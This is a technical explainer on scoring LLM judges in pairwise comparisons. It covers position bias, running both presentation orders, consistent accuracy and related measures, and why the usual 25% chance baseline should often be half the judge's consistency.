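# Scoring pairwise judgments in both presentation orders: consistent accuracy and its chance baseline

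## Why a judge is asked the same question in both orders

In pairwise judging, a judge, usually a large language model and sometimes a person, reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. Consistent accuracy is one measure of how good the judge is. It is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both presentation orders, once with that answer first and once with it second. Asking twice doubles the cost, but researchers do it because many judges change their pick when the same two answers swap places.

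### What the judge reads and what its verdicts are for

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical prompt. It tells the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, then presents the user's question, Assistant A's answer and Assistant B's answer. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Other prompts ask the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score wins.

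A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Presentation order cannot affect the result because the judge never sees the two answers together. Reward models worked this way in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges.

Marking a verdict right or wrong requires a label for which answer is better. Often the label is a human preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and recorded which was more truthful, more natural, better overall and so on. Other benchmarks, including JudgeBench, base the label on something checkable, such as whether an answer is correct. Some studies use no label and only test whether the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, which doesn't show whether it was right.

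Leaderboards use these verdicts to rank systems. *AgentLens* (2026), for example, ranks coding agents with GPT-5.4 as its fixed judge. The verdicts are also used in training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes setups in which an AI model ranks candidate answers and the ranking supplies the reward. This saves human labour but carries the judge's position bias into the reward. A judge can also pick the best of several drafts before the user sees any of them.

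### A verdict that changes on swapping

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears, regardless of its content. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the open model Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, and each time called it more detailed. It cited coverage of dress code and language when the GPT-3.5 answer was first, and of forms of address and eye contact when the Vicuna answer was first.

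In each run, the judge's explanation is true of the answer the judge chose, so someone who read only that run would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The standard prompt in that study told the judge to avoid position biases and not to let the order influence its decision, so such instructions are not much of a remedy.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls it a position flip when a judge's preferred answer changes after the two candidates swap places. If the pair has a correct answer, a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other.

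### What a single order hides

A judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% on a benchmark that puts the correct answer first in every pair, and 0% if the order is reversed. If the order varies, its accuracy is the share of pairs with the correct answer first, which need not be half. In PRIMEAPE, annotators who expressed a preference chose response A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety, so a judge that always picked A would agree with them on most of those pairs.

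Real judges can come close to this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four open-weight judges, including Gemma, which named different winners in the two orders on 78.8% of pairs. The paper infers that about 88% of Gemma's single-order choices follow the first position. That inference assumes position alone drives the choice. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time, independently in each run, will name different winners on about 79% of pairs (0.88² + 0.12²). The true figure will differ if content plays some part, but a single run from such a judge carries little information about the answers.

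A simple fix is to randomize the order of the two answers for each pair. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores about 50%, as it should. Zheng and colleagues mention random order as an option that can work at large scale. It does remove the distortion from an average over many verdicts, but it does not show which verdicts depend on order.

Suppose judge A recognizes the correct answer on half the pairs and picks whichever answer comes first on the rest. Judge B picks the correct answer on three quarters of the pairs and the wrong one on the rest, regardless of order. Under random order, both score about 75%, but swapping the answers would flip half of A's verdicts and none of B's. Splitting the results by position would show that A leans towards the first answer, but not on which pairs. Finding those pairs conventionally takes a second run on every pair, even those whose verdicts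 don't change. *Will the Judge Flip?* tries to avoid the second run by predicting flips from the model's internal activations during the first.

Balancing the order can also make differences in quality look smaller on average. When each answer appears first equally often, verdicts that follow position become noise, which pulls every comparison towards a draw. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models from judges' verdicts, measures this effect through a judge's sensitivity, or how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. On one dataset, averaging over both orders left the estimated sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout at 54% of the value obtained with a correction for position. For gemma-3n-E4B, it was 71%.

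### The double runs of 2023

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Choosing the order could therefore make either model look far better than the other.

They called a pair a conflict if the two orders gave different results. ChatGPT conflicted on 66 of the 80 pairs and GPT-4 on 37. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, whose answers were further from Vicuna's in quality, GPT-4 conflicted on only 4 of 80. Pairs also flipped often when the gap between the two scores was small and seldom when it was large. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the chosen answer changes, therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs.

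The remedy was to average each answer's scores over both orders. The better argument for doing this is that verdicts conflicted between the two orders, since the direct evidence that averaging made them more accurate is thin. Six GPT-4 samples in one randomly chosen order matched the human majority on 60.9% of questions, and three samples in each order matched it on 62.5%, a difference of about one question out of 80.

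Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule. They ran both orders, declared a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and called any disagreement a tie. To measure position bias, they sampled two GPT-3.5 answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, so that the answers in a pair were very similar. GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65.0% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The team acknowledged that this was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

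GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards the first answer in the MT-Bench test, but Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT, running on a GPT-3.5 model, favoured the second. The two tests used different answers and different prompts. One prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and the other asked for scores before the explanation. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and its remaining bias switched from the first answer to the second. It is probably safer to treat position bias as a property of a model with a particular prompt than of the model alone.

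### How large order effects are now

The most systematic count comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test suite called Sage. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question and 9,750 pairs in all. Thirteen models judged every pair in both orders, and did this for two sets of answers. In Sage-Easy, the six answers to each question come from six models of very different ability. In Sage-Hard, all six come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences are subtle.

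This measurement has no correct labels. A pair counts as consistent only if the judge picks the same winner in both orders or declares a tie in both. A tie in one order and a win in the other counts as inconsistent, so the inconsistency rates can be higher than the rate of outright reversals.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, Sage-Easy | Inconsistent pairs, Sage-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
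| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

According to the study's abstract, the top models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, fail to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the only GPT-5 model in the detailed results is GPT-5-Chat, whose rate on Sage-Hard is 43.6%.

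Some of the inconsistency comes from sources other than position bias, because a model can also give different verdicts on two identical runs. Twenty graduate students who judged pairs from 50 of the questions were also inconsistent, on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. However, different students judged the two orders, so those rates include ordinary disagreement between people.

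Newer judges still sometimes change their preference when the order is swapped. In *CodeHOI* (Park, Chang and Park, 2026), four models wrote programs that animate hands handling objects, then judged the rendered results. Twenty tasks with six pairings each gave 120 pairs, again with no correct label. Swapping the order changed the preference on 20.0% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5, 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 15.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 11.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The worst judge changed its preference on 24 pairs and the best on 14, too small a gap to rank the four with much confidence. These rates are lower than the 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they don't show that the problem is shrinking, because the CodeHOI pairs compare different models' work, as Sage-Easy does, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on only 7.2% of Sage-Easy.

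Judges still have difficulty with closely matched texts. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs in which the same answer carried the same advertisement in a different place. The advertisement was labelled as sponsored in 1,548 pairs and unlabelled in the same number. Even the most stable judges reversed roughly a quarter of their decisions when the order was swapped.

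A judge's average lean towards one position can hide how often its verdict changes with the order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of first-position wins strays from one half on MT-Bench. The deviation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.002, the smallest of any judge it tested, yet the same model was inconsistent on a quarter of the Sage-Hard pairs. The datasets differ, but the two results would be compatible even on the same dataset, because flips that favour the first answer cancel flips that favour the second. Other judges lean strongly towards one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) isolated 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an order effect. The model picked the answer shown second in both orders on 794 of them, and the answer shown first in both orders on one.

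Presentation order affects comparisons between whole systems less than it affects single verdicts. When the AgentLens team swapped the agents in a high-contrast pair, all five of its average measures kept their direction, and the team judged order effects secondary in its aggregate checks. In CodeHOI, all four judges ranked both GPT models above both Claude models, even though some verdicts flipped with the order. A leaderboard averages over many verdicts, and it can count a flipped pair as a tie, worth half a win to each side. There is no such averaging when a judge picks one draft out of several, which is the task Feng and colleagues designed Sage-Hard to resemble.

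## Running both orders and scoring each pair

Computing consistent accuracy requires a set of pairs with known correct answers and two runs of the judge on each pair. Each run returns a letter, and the scorer combines the two letters into one outcome.

### From two letters to one outcome

1. Build two prompts for each pair, one with the correct answer as A and one with it as B. The question, instructions and sampling settings stay the same.
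2. Send each prompt to the judge in a separate conversation and record the letter it picks.
3. Translate each letter into the answer it stood for in that prompt.
4. Assign the pair to one of four outcomes, R, W, P1 or P2, using the table below.
5. Count the pairs with each outcome and divide by the total number of pairs.

| Letter when the correct answer is A (shown first) | Letter when the correct answer is B (shown second) | Outcome |
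|---|---|---|
| A | B | R: right in both orders |
| B | A | W: wrong in both orders |
| A | A | P1: first-shown answer both times |
| B | B | P2: second-shown answer both times |

A judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives a different letter each time, so a repeated letter means the judge switched answers. Ai and colleagues write this rule as a map in which A should become B and B should become A after the swap. They call the share of pairs that break the rule the swap error, another name for the flip rate.

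The prompt itself can be short. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tell the judge to put correctness first, ignore style and length, and return A or B. They also use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so little besides the order differs between the two runs. Their formula for consistent accuracy is:

Acc = (1/|P|) Σ_{x∈P} 1[V̂(x) = V\*(x) ∧ V̂(x̄) = V\*(x̄)]

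Here P is the set of pairs, x is a question with its two answers in one order, and x̄ is the same question with the answers swapped. V̂ is the judge's verdict and V\* is the correct one. The bracket is 1 if both verdicts are correct and 0 otherwise.

This version needs no translation of letters, because each order has its own answer key. If V\*(x) is A, V\*(x̄) is B. If the correct answer in the first run is A and the code reuses that key for the second run, it counts P1 pairs as correct instead of R pairs. A judge that always picks A would then score 100% when its true score is 0%.

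Running a pointwise judge through the same code can reveal whether the code compares raw letters without translating them back to the answers they label. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so its flip rate should be close to zero, but this mistake would push it close to 100%. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pointwise reward model flipped on 0.19% of items, compared with 21.88% for a generative judge that reads both answers. Equal scores or small numerical differences between runs could account for the reward model's few flips.

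The denominator is always the number of pairs. Singh and colleagues' test sets have about 2,500 pairs each. Showing each pair in both orders produces about 5,000 prompts, but the sample size is still about 2,500. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, uses the term "order folding" for combining a pair's two verdicts into one outcome. It warns that counting the verdicts as independent observations would make the sample look twice as large as it is. It also reports the pairs whose outcome depends on order as a separate result.

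The four outcomes cover only pairs where both runs return A or B. Ties and unusable answers need a separate rule, which varies between papers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, counts a pair as flipped if either run gives an invalid output, so its flip rate can be higher than P1 + P2.

### Seven measures from four shares

Suppose a judge has run on 100 pairs, with 52 in R, 18 in W, 22 in P1 and 8 in P2. These four counts determine all the usual measures.

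| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy | R | 52% |
| Consistency | R + W | 70% |
| Flip rate | P1 + P2 | 30% |
| First-position accuracy | R + P1 | 74% |
| Second-position accuracy | R + P2 | 60% |
| Averaged accuracy | R + (P1 + P2)/2 | 67% |
| Optimistic accuracy | R + P1 + P2 | 82% |

First-position accuracy counts the 22 P1 pairs as correct because the judge picks the first answer on them in either order, and the correct answer comes first in this run. Averaged accuracy gives every flipped pair half credit, since exactly one of its two verdicts is right. It is also the expected score of a single run with the order chosen at random for each pair. Optimistic accuracy gives flipped pairs full credit because it requires only one correct verdict per pair.

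Consistency does not measure correctness. This judge's 70% includes the 18 pairs it got wrong in both orders as well as the 52 it got right in both.

P1 and P2 belong in separate columns because their sum hides the direction of the bias. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of AI-generated preference labels, calls the sum "% Same Position Preferred". It was 18% for the large version of Google's PaLM 2, 21% for the small version and 56% for the extra-small one. The large and small versions had similar totals, but when they chose the same position twice, the large version mostly chose the first answer and the small version mostly chose the second, as did the extra-small one. *BayesJudge* counts the two kinds of pair separately. Among 329 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini showed an order effect, the model picked the second answer both times on 273 and the first both times on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash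 showed an order effect on 142 pairs and favoured the second answer less strongly, picking it both times on 68 and the first both times on 38. For both models, the remaining pairs fitted neither pattern.

Published tables often leave out some of these measures, but readers may be able to calculate the missing ones. If every run gave a usable A or B, consistent accuracy and the two single-position accuracies determine all four shares. P1 is first-position accuracy minus consistent accuracy, P2 is second-position accuracy minus consistent accuracy, and W is the remainder. If either single-position accuracy is missing, optimistic accuracy can be used instead.

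### Other names for the score

Papers also call consistent accuracy "position-consistent accuracy", among other names. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls it "Pair Accuracy" and uses "Accuracy" for one run in random order. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) call it "ConsistentAcc" in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, a benchmark for judges of speech recordings. They call first- and second-position accuracy Acc@A and Acc@B, and their overall accuracy is the mean of the two. In some of their pairs a tie is the correct verdict, so the formulas above don't apply to their benchmark unchanged.

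The abbreviation "Acc" means consistent accuracy in Singh and colleagues' formula, but averaged accuracy in the tables of *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Those tables abbreviate consistent accuracy as "CA".

Even "CA" has two definitions in that paper. For pairs, the model must be right in both orders. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the team runs all 24 possible orders and counts a question as correct if the model's most frequent choice is correct, which is a much more lenient rule. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their trained Llama model has a CA of 33.2% and an Acc of 32.1%. For pairs, CA cannot be higher than Acc, because CA is R and Acc is R plus half the flips.

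### ContextualJudgeBench as a model protocol

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a good template for running and reporting the test. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs in eight groups of about 250. Each pair comes with a passage and contains either two answers to a question about it or two summaries of it.

The judge must apply four criteria in a fixed order. It first checks whether each answer was right to refuse or to attempt the question. If both answers are substantive, it prefers the one more faithful to the passage, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. Each group of pairs tests one of these steps. Some labels come from existing human annotations. For other pairs, the team had a language model write the worse answer, for instance by dropping key details from a good answer or padding it with quotations.

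In Run 1 the correct answer is always Response A, and in Run 2 it is always Response B, so Run 1 accuracy is first-position accuracy and Run 2 accuracy is second-position accuracy. A scorer could instead keep the dataset's original order for the first run and reverse it for the second. Consistent accuracy would be the same, but each run would mix pairs with the correct answer first and pairs with it second, so a strong position bias could leave the two run accuracies almost equal. Always putting the correct answer first in Run 1 doesn't reveal it to the judge, because the judge sees each pair separately.

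The standard prompt rules out ties. It also tells the judge that the two responses are equally likely to be better and that their order should not affect the verdict. The team reports consistent accuracy as its main result, along with Run 1 accuracy, Run 2 accuracy, optimistic accuracy and consistency.

These results are from early 2025, and the models are now old. OpenAI's o1 had the highest consistent accuracy, 55.3%. SFRJudge-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned for judging, scored 51.4%, and GPT-4o scored 45.8%. Random picking would score 25%.

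For o1, the paper reports a second-position accuracy of 66.2% and an optimistic accuracy of 68.3%, alongside the consistent accuracy of 55.3%. If all its verdicts were usable, these figures imply that P2 was 10.9%, P1 was 2.1% and W was 31.7%, which makes its consistency 87.0% and its averaged accuracy 61.8%. So o1 did lean towards the second answer when it flipped, but it more often chose the wrong answer in both orders. It did this on nearly a third of the pairs, and no correction for position would have helped with those.

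OffsetBias, a fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters, had an optimistic accuracy of 73.1%, higher than o1's. Its consistent accuracy was only 32.6%, so it flipped on 40.5% of pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a judge may raise the upper bound of its performance. Optimistic accuracy alone would be weak evidence for this, because flips raise it whatever their cause. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%, and one that guesses randomly and independently in each run averages 75%, slightly more than OffsetBias.

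The overall average also covers a wide range of scores. o1 scored 96.0% on pairs that test whether a judge rejects an unnecessary refusal, but 15.3% on pairs that test conciseness in question answering. In the conciseness pairs, correct answers average 116 tokens and wrong ones 281, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Even in Run 2, o1 picked the wrong answer on 65.9% of these pairs.

The prompt was part of the problem. When the team replaced the full list of criteria with an instruction to judge conciseness, o1's score on this group rose from 15.3% to 64.3%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 15.7% to 90.6%. The paper describes the effect of such prompts as minor overall, which is true of most of the other groups but not this one. A consistent-accuracy score, like a measurement of position bias, applies only to a judge used with a particular prompt.

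A judge can be right in both orders for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read six judges' explanations and check whether the intended criterion had decided each correct verdict. When they counted only the verdicts that passed, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so this figure is only a rough estimate.

### Moving the answers or moving the letters

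In the usual prompt, Response A comes first and Response B second. Swapping the answers between those two slots gives each answer a new position and a new letter at the same time. A judge that favours whatever comes first and a judge that favours the letter A will then produce the same P1 pairs. Telling them apart takes layouts in which B comes before A. For two answers X and Y, the possible layouts are:

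| Layout | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B |
| Standard swap | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B |
| Letters only | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A |
| Order only | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A |

Swapping only the letters makes a judge that follows the letter switch to the other response, while a judge that follows position keeps the same one. Swapping only the order has the opposite effect.

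Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran all three changes on a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had trained with PA-GRPO. This is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for correct choices and for making the same choice in both orders. JudgeBench and PreferenceBench, two sets of labelled pairs, gave contrasting results:

| What changed | Consistency, JudgeBench | Consistent accuracy, JudgeBench | Consistency, PreferenceBench |
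|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 79.0% | 45.8% | 62.8% |
| Order only | 45.5% | 27.7% | 66.9% |
| Both (standard swap) | 58.3% | 32.4% | 87.2% |

On JudgeBench, the model was much more sensitive to an answer's position than to its letter. The same was true by smaller margins on MT-Bench and RewardBench. On PreferenceBench, however, changing the letters caused slightly more flips than changing the order, and either change alone caused far more flips than the standard swap.

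This may be because the model was trained only on standard swaps, in which A always comes first, while both single changes put B first. The team also notes that the standard swap is closest to the training objective. The test covered only the trained model, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary judge's bias comes from letters and how much from positions.

The paper's JudgeBench figures can also be checked against the formulas. A pair that the judge gets right in only one order counts as inconsistent, so averaged accuracy can be at most consistent accuracy plus half of the inconsistent share. When only the letters change, that limit is 45.8 + 21.0/2 = 56.3%, which equals the reported accuracy. When only the order changes, the limit is just under 55.0%, which also matches. For the standard swap, the limit is 53.3%, but the reported accuracy is 57.1%. The three standard-swap figures cannot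 all come from the same set of verdicts, possibly because the accuracy leaves out unusable answers while the other two measures include them. The contrast between changing the letters and changing the order does not depend on the standard-swap figures.

The standard swap is the better choice for scores that will be compared with published ones, because ContextualJudgeBench and most similar benchmarks use it. The position bias it measures may include some preference for a letter. Running all four layouts can separate the two, but it takes twice as many judgments.

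## The 25% chance baseline and when it does not apply

A consistent accuracy of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what a judge would score if it could not tell which answer was correct. Papers usually put this chance baseline at 25%, which is right for a judge that guesses independently in each run, with equal odds for both answers. Few real judges behave like that, and the right baseline can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

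### Two fair guesses

Suppose a judge ignores both answers and tosses a fair coin in each run. It is right with probability 1/2 when the correct answer comes first, and with probability 1/2 when the correct answer comes second. The tosses are independent, so the probability of being right both times is

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The other three outcomes are just as likely, so over many pairs R, W, P1 and P2 are each about 25%. This judge's averaged accuracy and consistency are both 50%, but its consistent accuracy is only 25%.

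The 25% baseline assumes that every run ends in A or B, that the judge has no preference for either position, and that its second guess does not depend on its first. Xu and colleagues tell the judge not to declare ties, but no prompt can guarantee the other two conditions.

Food scientists use tests with the same arithmetic. In a duo-trio test, a taster tries a reference sample and then says which of two other samples matches it, so a guess is right half the time. In the double version, the taster does this twice and succeeds only by getting both right. Christensen and Brockhoff's manual for a statistics package, *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, includes an example from 2001 with 35 successes in 100 double tests and a guessing rate of 1/4. That 35% success rate is above the 25% expected from guessing, though it would be below chance in the single test.

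Position matters less in such a test if the tester randomizes the position of the matching sample each time. A taster who always picks the first sample then still succeeds 25% of the time. In the two-order test of a judge, the correct answer always changes position between runs, so a judge that always picks the first answer always fails.

### Dropping the assumptions

The baseline falls below 25% if the judge may also declare a tie and a tie counts as a failure. A judge that returns A, B or a tie with equal probability is right in one run out of three, and in both runs for one pair in nine, or 11.1%. The baseline changes if ties are scored differently.

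Now suppose the judge always returns A or B but prefers one position. Let b be the probability that it picks the first-shown answer, whatever the answers say. It is right with probability b when the correct answer comes first and 1 − b when the correct answer comes second. Its expected consistent accuracy is

b(1 − b).

The score is 25% at b = 0.5, 24% at 0.6, 16% at 0.8, 9% at 0.9 and 0% at 1. A preference for the second answer lowers it in the same way.

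A moderate lean toward one position lowers the chance score only slightly. If b is 1/2 + d, the formula becomes 1/4 − d². *Reliability without Validity* measured the size of d for 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the largest value was 0.192, for Qwen 3 8B. A guesser with that lean would still score 21.3%.

If b varies from pair to pair, the expected score is the average of b(1 − b) over all pairs, which is lower than b(1 − b) calculated from the average b. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer to mathematics questions and the second answer to everything else scores 0%. If half the questions are mathematical, this judge picks each position half the time and so appears to have no position bias.

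Human judges can also guess. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, asked four mathematicians which of two proofs took the less standard route, and showed 12 of the pairs three times each. A rater answering at random would be expected to make the same choice all three times on 3 of the 12. One rater did so on 4, and the others on between 9 and 11. This check could not distinguish random answers from a fixed preference for one side, but the rater's median time of about seven seconds per pair suggested that they were not reading the proofs in either case. Showing every pair in both orders does distinguish the two, because random answers put about a quarter of the pairs in P1 and a quarter in P2, while a fixed preference for the first answer puts them all in P1.

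The assumption of independent guesses is the least realistic. *Reliability without Validity* ran its judges at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A judge run this way responds to the text rather than guessing at random, and it may respond in the same way after the swap even if it cannot tell which answer is correct.

A judge that always picks the answer with more commas has a consistent accuracy of 50% on a benchmark where commas are unrelated to correctness. Swapping the answers never changes its choice, and that choice is correct on half the pairs. Its score is twice that of a judge that tosses a coin each time, although it is no better at identifying correct answers. A pointwise judge whose scores are unrelated to correctness also gets 50%. JudgeBench also sets its random-guessing baseline at 50%.

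Something similar may have happened on ContextualJudgeBench. In 250 of its pairs, the passage contains the answer to the question, so refusing to answer is wrong. In another 250, it does not, so refusing is correct. Skywork-70B, a fine-tuned judge, has a consistent accuracy of 82.4% on the first group and 11.2% on the second, for a mean of 46.8%. That is above 25%, but a judge that always preferred a substantive answer to a refusal, without checking the passage, would score 100% and 0%, for a mean of 50%. Xu and colleagues think a bias towards substantive answers may explain why judges do badly on the second group.

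### Half of the judge's consistency

All these baselines follow from one rule. Suppose a judge comparing answers X and Y picks X in both orders with probability p and Y in both orders with probability q, so its consistency is p + q. If its behaviour carries no information about correctness, X and Y are equally likely to be the correct answer whatever the judge does.

When X is correct, the judge is right in both orders with probability p and wrong in both with probability q. When Y is correct, the two probabilities trade places. Averaging the two cases gives

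expected R = (p + q)/2 = expected W.

A judge with no knowledge is therefore as often wrong in both orders as right in both, and its expected consistent accuracy is half its consistency:

chance baseline = consistency / 2.

The derivation doesn't require independent runs or a judge without position bias. It also holds when the judge can declare ties, as long as consistency counts only the pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. The judge that returns A, B or a tie at random then has a consistency of 2/9, and half of that is the 1/9 found above.

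| Consistency | Chance baseline | Example of a judge with no knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Always picks the first-shown answer |
| 25% | 12.5% | Guesses independently, but picks the first-shown answer about 85% of the time |
| 50% | 25% | Tosses a fair coin in each run |
| 80% | 40% | Follows an irrelevant rule on 80% of pairs and picks the first-shown answer on the rest |
| 100% | 50% | Follows an irrelevant rule on every pair |

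A judge that guesses independently in each order has an expected consistency of at most 50%, because 2b(1 − b) is never more than 1/2. A judge that is clearly more consistent must be responding to something in the answers, though not necessarily to their quality.

Most current judges pick the same answer in both orders well over 50% of the time. Among the 16 judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Ignoring ties, these rates imply baselines of about 45.5% and 41.5%. A judge with a typical flip rate could therefore score 40% on either benchmark, far above the usual 25% baseline, and still be no better than chance at picking the correct answer.

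The baseline can also differ between benchmarks for the same judge. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, so its baseline drops from about 46% to 37%. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, which lowers its baseline from about 44% to 31%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, so their baselines are higher there.

If every verdict is a usable A or B, there is a shortcut for finding the baseline. The gap between a judge's score and its baseline is R − (R + W)/2, or (R − W)/2, and averaged accuracy exceeds 50% by exactly the same amount. A judge therefore beats its own baseline only if its averaged accuracy is above 50%. A reader who has both scores but not the consistency can calculate

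chance baseline = consistent accuracy − averaged accuracy + 50%.

For o1 on the whole of ContextualJudgeBench, this gives 55.3 − 61.8 + 50 = 43.5%, which is half of its 87.0% consistency.

### Why a score below 25% does not prove a lack of skill

In the PA-GRPO study, Zheng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training it themselves. Its consistent accuracy on MT-Bench was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from coin-tossing. But its consistency was only 25.2%. It was wrong in both orders on 3.0% of pairs and changed its verdict when the order was reversed on 74.8%.

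So the model was right on 88% of the pairs it judged consistently, compared with the 50% expected from a judge with no knowledge. Its consistent accuracy was 9.6 percentage points above its own baseline of 12.6%. On PreferenceBench, consistent accuracy was 22.1% and consistency was 22.6%, so almost every consistent verdict was correct.

The consistent pairs are probably easier than the rest, because a judge is more likely to keep its choice when one answer is plainly better. The 88% therefore does not mean that the model could have judged 88% of all pairs correctly.

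Those scores came from a prompt that asked for the verdict directly, and they somewhat understate the model's ability. When the same model reasoned step by step before answering, its consistency on MT-Bench rose to 68.2% and its consistent accuracy to 58.0%. The share of consistent verdicts that were correct hardly changed, at 85%, so the gain in consistent accuracy came almost entirely from the model flipping its choice on fewer pairs.

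A judge can also score below 25% because it consistently picks the wrong answer in both orders. This is the better explanation for o1's 15.3% on the 255 ContextualJudgeBench pairs that test conciseness in question answering. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges may do poorly on these pairs because they prefer longer answers.

By a rough calculation, o1 picked the wrong answer in both orders on at least 49% of the 255 conciseness pairs, assuming that all its verdicts were usable. When the correct answer came second, o1 picked the wrong one on 65.9% of these pairs. On each of those, it either picked the wrong answer in the other order too or picked the first-shown answer both times. It picked the first-shown answer twice on only about 2.1% of the benchmark's 2,000 pairs, or 42 pairs. Even if all 42 were conciseness pairs, they would make up only 16.5% of the 255. Subtracting that from 65.9%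 leaves 49.4%.

So o1 was wrong in both orders at least three times as often as it was right in both. Its consistency was at least 65%, so its baseline was at least 32%, more than twice its actual score. A judge without relevant information would not score so far below its baseline. o1's choices were related to which answer was correct, but it tended to pick the incorrect one.

The other judges' results on these pairs also fit a preference for length. All nine general-purpose models in the study scored below 25%. OffsetBias scored highest of the 20 judges, at 46.3%. Its developers trained it on examples meant to counteract judges' biases.

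### Rescaling a score from its baseline

Scores with different baselines are easier to compare as a fraction of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The result is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect judge. It is negative for a judge that scores below the baseline.

The same formula is standard in sensory science. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, explains it by imagining that some tasters always detect the difference between two products and the others always guess. If a share p_d detect it and a guess is right with probability p_g, the share of correct answers is

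p_c = p_g + p_d(1 − p_g).

Solving for p_d gives the rescaled score. Christensen adds that a clean split between people who always detect the difference and people who always guess is almost never realistic. That split is no more realistic for language models, which may lean towards the correct answer without always picking it. So a rescaled score of 40% doesn't mean that a judge knows the answer to 40% of the pairs.

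The result depends heavily on the baseline, as four of the scores discussed so far show:

| Judge and pairs | Consistent accuracy | Half of consistency | Rescaled from 25% | Rescaled from half of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 22.2% | 12.6% | −3.7% | 11.0% |
| o1, conciseness pairs | 15.3% | at least 32% | −12.9% | −25% or lower |
| o1, all of ContextualJudgeBench | 55.3% | 43.5% | 40.4% | 20.9% |
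| OffsetBias, all of ContextualJudgeBench | 32.6% | 29.8% | 10.1% | 4.1% |

A 25% baseline makes the results for Llama on MT-Bench and o1 on the conciseness pairs look similar, because both rescaled scores are below zero. When each judge's own baseline is used, Llama's score is above zero and o1's is far below it. Over the whole benchmark, using o1's own baseline instead of 25% lowers its rescaled score by almost half, because a judge as consistent as o1 would get many pairs right in both orders by luck.

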